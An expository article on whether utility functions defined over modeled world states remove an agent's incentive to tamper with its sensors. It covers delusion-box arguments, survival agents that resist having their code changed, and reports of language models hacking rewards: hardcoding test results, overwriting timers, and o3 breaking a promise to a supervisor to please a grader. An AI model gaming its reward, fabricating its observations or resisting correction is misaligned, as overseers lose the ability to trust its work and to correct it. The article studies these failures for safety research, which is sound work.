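# Utility functions over modeled world states, and whether they remove the incentive to tamper with sensors

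## What does it mean to value observations, and what does it mean to value states of the world?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In artificial intelligence, a designer uses one to specify what an agent should achieve, and the agent picks the action it expects to bring the highest score. The designer has to choose the function's input. It can be what the agent's sensors deliver, such as the image from a camera, or the state of the world, such as whether the floor in front of the camera is clean.

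The choice matters because an agent can often change what its sensors deliver without changing anything the designer cares about. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that stops driving when it discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. This is sensor tampering, which means changing the relation between the world and the observation beyond what the designer intended. The definition includes the designer's intent because a robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, and no designer would object to that. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the field's word for such behavior, "wireheading", to a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which rats neglected their food to keep stimulating their brains' pleasure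 centers through a wire, though the word itself came from Larry Niven's science fiction.

### The agent and its environment

The standard setting divides time into steps. At each step the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation, which is whatever its sensors deliver. The state is how the world is at that step, whether or not the agent can see it.

Observations usually show much less than the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot navigating a large office building. The robot sometimes fails to move or turns too far, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A single observation is not enough to determine where it is, so it has to use its full history of actions and observations. Even then, it may be almost sure that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but not know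 whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh.

The mathematical form of this setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Besides its sets of states, actions and observations, it has three functions:

- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.
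- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so that older events have no further influence.

In this textbook version, the reward depends on the state. But a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards as it goes along, receives them through the same channel as all its other information. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* therefore splits each observation of its reinforcement-learning agent into a reward signal and other information about the environment. An agent that can alter its observations can also alter its reward.

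An agent in this setting chooses by expected utility: it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. When the consequences stretch over many steps, the agent also has to count what it will do later. Ring and Orseau give a planning rule that, in slightly simplified notation, takes two lines:

V(h) = w · u(h) + max over a of V(ha)

V(ha) = Σ over o of P(o | ha) · V(hao)

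Here h is a history, ha is that history followed by action a, and hao is ha followed by observation o. The value of a history is its utility u(h) times a weight w for how much this time step counts, plus the value of the best next action. The value of an action is the average value of the histories hao that might result, weighted by the probability of each observation. The rule allows u to be any function from histories to numbers, and an agent that plans perfectly will pursue a badly chosen u as competently as a good one.

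### World models and belief states

To use the planning rule, an agent needs the probabilities P(o | ha). It gets them from a world model, which describes how hidden states evolve and how they produce observations. In a POMDP, the functions T and O are the world model. A programmer can sometimes write the model in advance, for example as a map of the office building. Hibbard expects more complex agents will have to learn their world models, because no one can write a model of the physical world beforehand.

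The theoretical extreme of such a learner is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count more. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hibbard recounts that Hutter proved AIXI optimal, but no computer can run it.

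An agent's history grows longer at every step, so the agent needs some way to condense it. The usual summary is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states. Kaelbling and colleagues consider keeping only the most probable state, but reject this as insufficient. A lost robot should act differently from one that knows where it is, perhaps by looking for a landmark, and it can do so only if its summary includes its uncertainty. If the belief state is computed correctly, no further detail of the history would improve the agent's estimate of the present state.

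The agent updates its belief state b by Bayes' rule after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ over s of T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state s′. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to states that would have made the observation likely and less to the others, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

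An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows the update in numbers. A robot stands in a row of four squares, numbered west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the robot recognizes it on arrival. The other squares look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. If the robot runs into the end of the row, it stays where it is. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal.

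| Square | Belief before | After the move | After not seeing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

The robot can be in square 2 after the move only if it began in square 1 and the move succeeded, which has probability 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.300. Not seeing the goal rules out square 3, and the remaining probabilities add up to 0.667, so the probability of square 2 becomes 0.300 / 0.667 = 0.450. If the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in square 4 rises to 0.736. The two observations were the same, and neither alone would distinguish square 4 from square 1, but the robot can partly tell them apart because it also knows which moves it attempted.

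### The two kinds of utility

An observation-based utility is a score that the agent computes from its observations alone. In the simplest case it depends only on the latest one, and a received reward is an example. A model-based utility begins with a function U(s) that assigns a number to each state. The agent cannot evaluate U(s) directly, since it does not have s, so it takes the expectation of U(s) given its history. In symbols:

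- Observation-based utility: u(o)
- Model-based utility: E[U(s) | h] = Σ over s of b(s) · U(s), where b(s) = P(s | h)

The model-based formula has long been used in planning. Kaelbling and colleagues use the same weighted sum, with R(s, a) in place of U(s), to turn a reward on states into a reward on belief states. Hibbard proposed a utility function of this form for agents that must learn their world models, to stop them from falsifying their own observations. Such a function has to depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, because the agent infers its world model from both. Hibbard calls this a critical difference.

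People seem to value many things in the model-based way. Hibbard gives his dogs as an example. He can't see them as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he hears nothing, he believes they are resting. He judges them to be reasonably happy, and that judgment is about the dogs, even though he is not currently observing them. When he watches a film on television, he sees things that are not there, but he knows they are make-believe, and they don't change his view of how the dogs are doing.

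It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it values observations or states of the world. The forum post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives the example of Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. An observer could also describe her as caring only about her observations and strongly disliking the observation of entering one. Both descriptions fit everything she does, although the second is more contrived. The distinction therefore concerns how an agent computes its utility.

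### A floor, a camera and a roll of tape

Suppose a cleaning robot faces a dirty floor and can take one action. A clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty floor 0, minus a penalty for the action. Scrubbing has a penalty of 0.2 and cleans the floor with probability 0.9. The robot can instead tape a picture of a clean floor over its camera lens, which has a penalty of 0.05, leaves the floor dirty and makes the camera show "clean" with certainty. Without the picture, the camera shows the floor as it is.

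If the utility function is observation-based and gives 1 whenever the camera shows "clean", scrubbing is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 and taping is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the robot chooses taping. If the utility function is model-based and gives 1 for a clean floor, scrubbing is still worth 0.70, but taping is worth 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, which is worse than doing nothing.

| Action | Cost | Value when the score depends on the camera | Value when the score depends on the floor |
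|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrub | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tape | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Scrub and tape | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With the camera-based score, taping beats scrubbing whenever less than 0.30 is deducted for it, so it would win even if its deduction were somewhat larger than scrubbing's. Even if a better brush meant that scrubbing never failed, scrubbing would be worth 0.80, still less than the 0.95 for taping. With the floor-based score, taping is never worthwhile, however small the deduction, because the tape does nothing to the floor.

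The value of −0.05 follows from the belief update. The robot's history includes the taping, and its world model predicts that a covered camera shows "clean" whether the floor is clean or dirty. An observation that is equally likely in both states cannot shift the probabilities between them. The floor was dirty before, so the robot still gives probability 0 to its being clean. After scrubbing, the same observation raises that probability to 1 because the history is different.

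Without the tape, the two robots behave identically because both scrub, so a designer who tested them that way could not tell which utility function each one had. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* contains the same warning about an agent that does not yet know it can fool its sensors.

Everitt and colleagues use a similar example, in which an agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area on a grid. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain square. They compare the fake to a small picture stuck on part of the camera lens, which moves with the agent. The agent collects the most reward by filling its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. The tape and the fake diamonds are simple examples of what Ring and Orseau call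 a delusion box, any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

### The agent has only a model of the state

The last column of the table assumes direct access to the state of the floor, which no real robot has, so the floor-based score is a less complete answer than the table suggests. A real robot uses images, its record of its own actions and its world model to compute the probability that the floor is clean. Kaelbling and colleagues noticed that, under their own formula, an agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing" that it is in a good state. They regard this as harmless because the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so the probabilities in its belief state are the true ones and the expected reward is the true expected reward.

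A utility function over modeled world states can still reward sensor tampering if the model is wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot's model treats the camera as always accurate, ignoring the possibility of a picture over the lens, and allows a 1 percent chance that somebody else has cleaned the floor. If a picture of a clean floor then covers the lens while the floor is still dirty, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a clean floor at 0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0) = 1. The model-based utility function therefore assigns the dirty floor maximum utility, just as a utility function over camera images would.

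*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defends model-based utility but concedes that the utility function would ideally apply to the state of the environment itself. Agents have to infer models from their interactions with the environment, so a function of the model is the best option available, and errors in the model become errors in the utility. Even a model without serious errors is an approximation, because the agent has seen only a limited stretch of history and has limited computing power to learn from it.

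## Why would an agent that values its observations fabricate them?

An agent will fabricate its observations if it can and if the fabricated observations score higher than the real ones. The robot with the roll of tape is an invented example that meets both conditions. In 2011, Ring and Orseau examined how far the problem extends by considering four idealized agents with different utility functions, unlimited computing power and full control over their own observations. They argued that three of the four would use this control to deceive themselves.

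### The box and the inner environment

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings in two. The inner environment is the world that the designer cares about. Between it and the agent sits the delusion box, which receives each observation oᵉ from the inner environment and passes on

o = d(oᵉ)

where d is any function that turns observations into observations. At first d leaves everything unchanged. But the agent can rewrite d at every step, because the code for d is part of its action. Each action is a pair ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, in which d is a program for the box to run and aᵉ is what the agent does in the inner environment. The program might overwrite a single number in the observation, or it might ignore the inner environment altogether and play back a recording.

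This set-up makes self-deception easy. Programming the box carries no penalty, whereas taping the camera carried a small one, and the inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot react to it. The agent still has to find the box, since it does not know at first that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to make P(DB), its estimate of the probability that a delusion box exists, as high as their arguments require.

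Everitt and Hutter (2016) adapted the delusion box in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, making the distorting function part of the state and applying it only to rewards. An agent then deludes itself by bringing about a state in which, for example, it receives a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. The tape over the camera is closer to this version than to the original, because it stays in place once the robot has applied it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) noted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an experimenter can attach a delusion box to any reinforcement-learning environment. They thought it would be more valuable to build simulations in which one arises naturally, for example because the agent can alter the light waves around it.

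### Four utility functions

All four agents follow the planning rule V(h) given earlier and differ only in their utility u and time weight w. Each starts with a prior ρ over possible environments, which are computer programs, as in AIXI. ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs that fit a history h.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Time steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next m steps, equally |
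| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Every step, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step that lies m steps ahead |

The utility −ρ(h) measures what the agent has learned, so the agent gains by ruling environments out. Suppose it considers four environments possible and gives each a weight of 0.25. If an observation contradicts one of them, ρ(h) falls from 1 to 0.75 and the agent's utility rises from −1 to −0.75.

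### The reinforcement learner

The reinforcement learner's reward is one part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace that part with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest alone. Before it gives up ordinary rewards for this, it has to be sufficiently confident that the box exists. Let P stand for P(DB), and let r be the mean reward per step that the agent expects if it does not use the box. Then, per step:

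- If the agent programs the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not. The value is at least P.
- If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not. The value is at most P · r + (1 − P) · 1, which equals 1 − P · (1 − r).

Programming the box is certain to be better once P > 1 − P · (1 − r). Collecting the terms in P gives P · (2 − r) > 1, and therefore

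P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent with a mean reward of 0.6 will use the box by the time it thinks the box is 71 percent likely to exist (1 / 1.4). With a mean reward of 0.9, the threshold is 91 percent (1 / 1.1). The more reward an agent earns honestly, the surer it must be before it switches, so making the real task easier raises the threshold. But the threshold stays below 100 percent as long as the mean reward r is below 1.

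The threshold is an upper limit because the derivation's assumptions favor honest behavior. It assumes the agent gets a perfect reward in every world that has no box, and nothing if it tries to program a box that isn't there. An agent that expected a reward of 0.6 from honest behavior, with or without a box, would switch at 60 percent. If it still received 0.6 after a failed attempt, any probability above zero would be enough. Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that the agent uses the box "no later than" the point where P(DB) passes the threshold. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) formalizes conditions for POMDPs under which controlling the reward channel is strictly better than doing the task.

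More careful planning would not stop an agent from using the box. Ring and Orseau remark that this is true even of a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Its proofs would rely on the same utility function, under which using the box is an improvement.

### The goal-seeker

A goal-seeking agent may look safer, since it has no reward signal to forge. But Ring and Orseau define its goal on observations alone, so it can forge the evidence of success. Let n be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, and let l be the number of steps that the agent would need to reach the goal by acting in the inner environment. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Programming the box to play the n observations is therefore worth at least P · 2⁻ⁿ, while doing the real work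 is worth 2⁻ˡ whether or not a box exists. The agent uses the box once

P(DB) > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ

Suppose a delivery robot's goal is to see a parcel in front of the right door for three steps in a row, at the end of a trip that takes ten steps in all. The threshold is 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.008, so the robot fakes the delivery if it gives the box a 1 percent chance. The threshold would be 0.5 for a four-step trip and less than one in a hundred thousand for a twenty-step trip. The reinforcement learner's threshold never falls below one half, but the goal-seeker's has no such floor and is lowest for long tasks, which a designer would most like to hand over. The argument gives the agent no reason to cheat only when the honest route is as short as the forgery (l = n).

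The reinforcement learner can overwrite its reward and still observe the world accurately, but the goal-seeker has to replace its observations, so it can't see the world while it is fabricating them. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use and find the goal-seeker closer to the human case than the reinforcement learner, which can still reason and take in information.

### The predictor and the knowledge-seeker

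The prediction-seeking agent has no reward or goal to counterfeit, but it still uses the box because the output of its own program is easier to predict than the world. Ring and Orseau argue this by counting errors. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the environments still under consideration, measured by their weight. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1024, the agent makes about ten errors before identifying it. But the agent only needs to be convinced that its environment contains a box. If all environments with boxes have a combined weight of, say, 1/8, that takes about three errors. Once those environments hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to produce endless zeros, or anything else it can predict, and makes no more mistakes.

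Given the same numbers, the knowledge-seeking agent makes the opposite choice and gives up the box to learn more about the world. An endless row of zeros teaches it nothing, because every environment with a box would have returned those zeros when given that program. The zeros rule out none of these environments, so ρ(h) cannot fall below 1/8. Observations from the inner environment can rule them out one after another and bring ρ(h) down toward 1/1024. The agent's utility depends on its actions as well as its observations, and its actions include the program it sent to the box. Similarly, the cleaning robot with the floor-based score ignored its taped camera because its history recorded the taping.

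Ring and Orseau state this result cautiously. It concerns an optimal version of the agent that already knows how the true environment will respond to its actions, and they say they "expect" the learning version to behave similarly. They claim that the agent will not "consistently" use the box, so it may still use it occasionally, such as to try it out.

The result also depends on what the box can produce. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the knowledge-seeker may prefer real observations if programs in the box cannot generate random ones. If the box could flip coins, and the agent's prior included environments with chance in them, each flip would halve ρ(h) without teaching the agent anything about the world. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguishes two later versions of the agent. An entropy-seeking agent values unpredictable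 observations, so it would value the coin flips. An information-seeking agent values the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in, and coin flips unrelated to the environment would not change those beliefs.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That answer is unsatisfying for designers, who mostly want something other than knowledge. A knowledge-seeking robot in a dirty room would study the floor and clean it only if cleaning taught it something. Hibbard made a related complaint, that the agent's utility and time weights are "very specialized". He looked for a remedy that would work for other goals and found one in scoring modeled states.

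### When the environment can alter the agent

The agents so far are immortal and lose nothing by spending their time with the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An outside machine with unlimited speed runs whatever code is there. The agent's action now has a third part, a proposal for the next version of its code, and each observation includes the code as the environment has left it.

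For comparison, they define a survival agent. Its utility is 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise, so all it seeks is to remain as it is. They then argue that the optimal reinforcement learner with access to a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent, under two conditions:

- The agent's code can only be the original or that of a "simpleton", which takes the same action forever and makes the box output 0.
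- The information part of the observation has room for everything that the inner environment delivers, including the true reward. The agent can then forge its reward without losing sight of the world.

Under these conditions, an optimal reinforcement learner whose code is intact sets its reward to 1 at every step. If the environment replaces that code with the simpleton, the reward drops to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, just like the survival agent's utility. Both agents look m steps ahead, so the same behavior is best for both.

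The true reward no longer appears in the calculation. Suppose m is 100 and the designer offers a task with a small risk of damaging the agent's code. The agent can already expect 100 units of forged reward if it stays safe. The task cannot add to that total, but the damage could reduce it, so the agent refuses, however much true reward the designer offers.

An agent that wants only to survive may also stop learning. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores the code. After enough deletions, the survival agent never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the environment has become harmless.

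A goal-seeker can't observe the real world while using the delusion box, but may need to observe it to stay alive. Ring and Orseau think it might first look for a safe state in which it can use the box undisturbed, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. An agent that eliminates threats to its forged observations could be dangerous to people who want to switch it off, as well as useless. A predictor faces the same dilemma, because it can't learn about dangers without making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker has to survive to learn, but it gets no utility from survival alone, and Ring and Orseau argue that it does not reduce to a survival agent.

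The exact equivalence holds only in the special case where an agent's program is either intact or reduced to a simpleton. Real damage has more than two grades, and an altered agent might still forge its reward competently. Ring and Orseau say that the argument has a more general meaning and that it is "reasonable to assume" that the learning agent will behave like the optimal one, but they prove neither. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that once an agent's reward is at its maximum, the agent can improve its prospects only by making sure the reward stays there.

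### How firm the arguments are

Ring and Orseau say they call their results "statements" and the support for them "arguments", rather than "theorems" and "proofs", because the reasoning is less rigorous. Hibbard agrees that the arguments about the box look formal but are not complete proofs. This matters little for the reinforcement learner, because the inequality is short enough to check by hand. The claim about the knowledge-seeker is less secure, because Ring and Orseau argue it only for the optimal agent and expect the learning agent to come to resemble the optimal one.

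This argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The agent must follow the planning rule, so that it maximizes its utility by construction, and it must have explored enough to discover the box. Engineers train most present-day systems by adjusting a neural network after each reward, not by having them follow the planning rule, and the finished network may or may not aim at reward.

### Does training produce an agent that aims at reward?

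Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that training an agent with reward usually doesn't make it pursue reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) deals with policy-gradient methods, which make a network more likely to repeat the kinds of action that led to reward. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations were active in the network at the time, which were probably those for recognizing trash, grabbing it and carrying it to the can. The robot later learns that it could press the button itself, but its decisions still come from those computations, which are about trash. It would have a reason to seize the button only if thoughts about reward had already been guiding its actions when the reward arrived.

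Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it selects equally for everything that accompanies high reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors seeking reward, the goal and red objects equally. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that care mainly about it.

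Turner also disputes the assumption that agents explore thoroughly. Some learning algorithms provably reach an optimal policy eventually, but only if the agent explores thoroughly. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of a highly rewarding state back through all the states that lead to it. If people learned this way, Turner writes, a rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually force them to travel there. Real agents do not try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself. An agent that understands how pressing the button would change its values also has a reason to avoid it, since a robot that came to care about button presses would stop clearing trash.

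None of this contradicts Ring and Orseau's formal result about agents that maximize observation-based utility. Turner accepts that AIXI is "explicitly a reward-maximizer" and would take control of its reward, but he denies that real systems become like AIXI as they grow more capable. The dispute is therefore about which agents training produces. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner allows that the choice of algorithm might matter.

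Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, gave up part of the traditional argument in a forum exchange with Turner. He agreed that the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply that learners try to seize their reward, and called that a false explanation of the worry. But he still argued that feedback alone cannot train a system to pursue the intended goal instead of the feedback itself. Suppose a person rewards a robot in 100 training episodes, 98 times because the trash is in the can and twice because the robot has hidden it under a rug and fooled the person. A network that pursues "trash in the can" fits 98 of the rewards, while one that pursues "whatever makes the person press the button" fits all 100. More generally, a system that correctly models the process behind its feedback will predict that feedback at least as well as any equally competent rival.

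Turner replied that the order in which a network learns things can affect which values it ends up with, even when the content of the feedback cannot. If a network learns to care about trash before it knows anything about its training, those values may already earn all the available reward, leaving little pressure to replace them. Demski disagreed, though with low confidence. He suspected that in deep networks all the competing possibilities are in some sense present from the start, so the order of the evidence makes little difference, and that this was more likely to be true of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner also rejected the framing, because in his view reinforcement learning shapes how a network acts and does not select among hypotheses about where reward comes from. Demski's argument shows that feedback fails to rule out a reward-seeking network, but not that training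 will produce one.

Both men have since commented on newer systems. Turner wrote *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* after language models had become known for cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test results directly into their code. He classes this as specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the task, and distinguishes it from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence he cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead the model Claude step by step toward editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner withdraws his 2022 argument that a system cannot learn to seek reward early in training because it does not yet know what reward is. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the training can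 strengthen thoughts they already have about it. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely, although he still predicts that it will not emerge spontaneously from ordinary training.

The distinction is harder to draw when sensors are involved. A commenter on Turner's essay described a model that was supposed to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. Another replied that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function and not part of it. On that reading, the model tampered with a sensor but left its reward function alone. An agent can therefore fabricate its observations in the way Ring and Orseau feared without pursuing reward in the strict sense that Turner rejects.

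More recently, in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), Demski discusses OpenAI's o1, an early language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. He argues that such training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, including patterns that people cannot interpret, and that relying on it more brings us closer to a world where designers have to specify values exactly right. The ability of earlier language models to pick up ordinary human concepts had encouraged him, and he worries that this advantage will be lost.

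The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could not complete the task without it.

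| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over a training run that included no safety training. In coding tasks, the models also became more likely on average to side with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied by task. This is evidence against the expectation that training mostly strengthens concern for the task itself. Højmark and colleagues explain, much as Demski does, that a policy that correctly anticipates the grader receives high reward, so training has no way to penalize it.

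Still, following the grader's preferences is a weaker tendency than the one Turner argued against. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues approval only as a means to something else, and the promise test offered no opportunity to alter the reward. One of their transcripts comes closer to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. According to their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. The researchers describe their transcripts as cherry-picked, so this one shows that the behavior occurs but not how often.

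## How does a utility function over modeled states work, and why does it reject the delusion box?

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner and goal-seeker compute utility from observations alone, so a forged observation gives them the same utility as a real one. Hibbard proposed an agent that learns the world model that best explains its history, uses that model to infer the world's hidden states, and assigns utility to those states. This changes only the function u(h) inside the planning rule V(h).

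### From a history to a score

The agent begins by choosing a world model. AIXI keeps every program that fits its history and weights them all, but Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one:

λ(h) = argmax over q of P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here q is a program that might be producing the agent's observations. P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in the history h, given the actions in h. The prior weight ρ(q) is 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits, and "argmax" picks the program with the largest product of the two. The programs can include random steps, so a single program can describe a random world.

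Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair coin produces them with probability 0.125, so these three observations hardly favor either program, and the agent picks the shorter one. If 80 of 100 observations are 1, the biased program makes that history more than 200 million times as probable as the fair coin does. Each extra bit of code halves a program's prior weight, so the agent then picks the biased program unless its code is at least 28 bits longer.

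Hibbard at first knew of no algorithm for finding the best program, but later proved in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that such an algorithm exists for any finite history. The agent can always write a program that lists its observations, which reproduces the history with certainty. Longer programs have a lower prior weight, so they can never beat the list, and the agent only has to search programs that are no longer than it. The number of candidates roughly doubles with each added bit of length, so a real agent would still need an approximation.

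The agent next infers the hidden states. Let z be one possible sequence of the program's internal states. A program with chance in it can produce the same observations by way of different sequences, so the agent uses Bayes' rule to give each one a probability P(z | h, q), much as it would for single states. The utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

This is the weighted average E[U(s) | h], except that it covers whole sequences of states, takes all its probabilities from a single model, and lets the score depend on the agent's actions as well as on the states.

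The agent can't use a utility function of this kind until it has learned a model. Until time step M, it therefore follows a training utility that motivates it only to learn. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests −ρ(h), the utility of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker. At step M the agent switches to its mature utility function, the formula above. A designer with experience of similar agents might choose M in advance, or the agent might switch once its predictions are accurate enough. In many real settings the agent should keep learning after the switch, so Hibbard suggests alternating between the two functions. The designer has to write the mature function before the model exists, so the function uses a description to identify its goal variable, the feature of the world it should depend on. Hibbard assumes that this description will match something in the model.

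### First example: guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard tests the proposal in a world made of three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step they change as follows:

- s becomes 1 if exactly one of r and v was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value instead.
- r takes the value that s had.
- v takes the value that r had.

The agent has two sensors, which show s and v. No sensor shows r, the goal variable. Without the random flips, the world repeats a seven-step cycle, unless all three variables start at 0, in which case they stay at 0.

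| Step | s (first sensor) | v (second sensor) | r (no sensor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At each step the agent sets four action variables. The first, a, is its guess at r, and the agent's mature utility is 1 when the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The second, b, turns on the delusion box, and the last two, c and d, determine what the sensors show while the box is on. None of the four affects the hidden variables.

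Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn these rules during training. Two binary sensors have only four joint readings, too few to track a seven-step cycle. When the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the readings usually resume at the right place in the cycle, so something other than the sensors must track it. Hibbard also wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. The argument is not a full proof, because the random flips could happen to coincide with one of the agent's actions and lead it to learn a false rule, but Hibbard considers this overwhelmingly unlikely after long training. The agent has to use the box during training to learn what the box does.

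His Proposition 3 states that the mature agent will leave the box off. Let p be the agent's probability that r is 1. A guess of 1 is then worth p and a guess of 0 is worth 1 − p, so the best guess is worth the larger of the two. This value is 0.5 if the agent considers both values of r equally likely and 1 if it is certain. To score well, the agent therefore needs p to be close to 0 or 1.

With the box off, the agent can be certain of r, because r always equals the previous value of s, which the agent has just seen. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives an accuracy of 0.99, but the equations imply 1, since any random flip has already happened by the time the agent sees s. With the box on, the agent has to calculate the cycle from the last real readings, and each unseen flip can make that calculation wrong.

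| Steps with the box on before the guess | Value of the best guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 0.51 |

The agent leaves the box off because the forged readings would gain it nothing and reduce its accuracy on r. A single step with the box on lowers the value of the next guess by only 0.01, and the agent recovers once it sees s again. If each use saved the agent something worth more than 0.01, perhaps some electricity, it would do better to turn the box on occasionally.

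### Second example: predicting a visible variable

In the second example, the agent can see the goal variable but has to predict it. The hidden state again has three binary variables. Two form a counter that repeats every four steps. The third, s, is the goal variable, which takes a new random value once every four steps and otherwise stays the same. A single sensor shows s unless the box is on. The agent gets utility 1 if its guess at one step equals s at the next step, and 0 otherwise.

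In three cases out of four, s is about to keep its value, so the agent predicts it correctly. In the fourth case, s is about to take a random value, and the agent is right half the time. Its average utility is therefore

¾ · 1 + ¼ · ½ = 0.875

If the agent keeps the box on permanently, it never learns the random values. It then has a 50% chance of being right at each step, so its average falls to 0.5.

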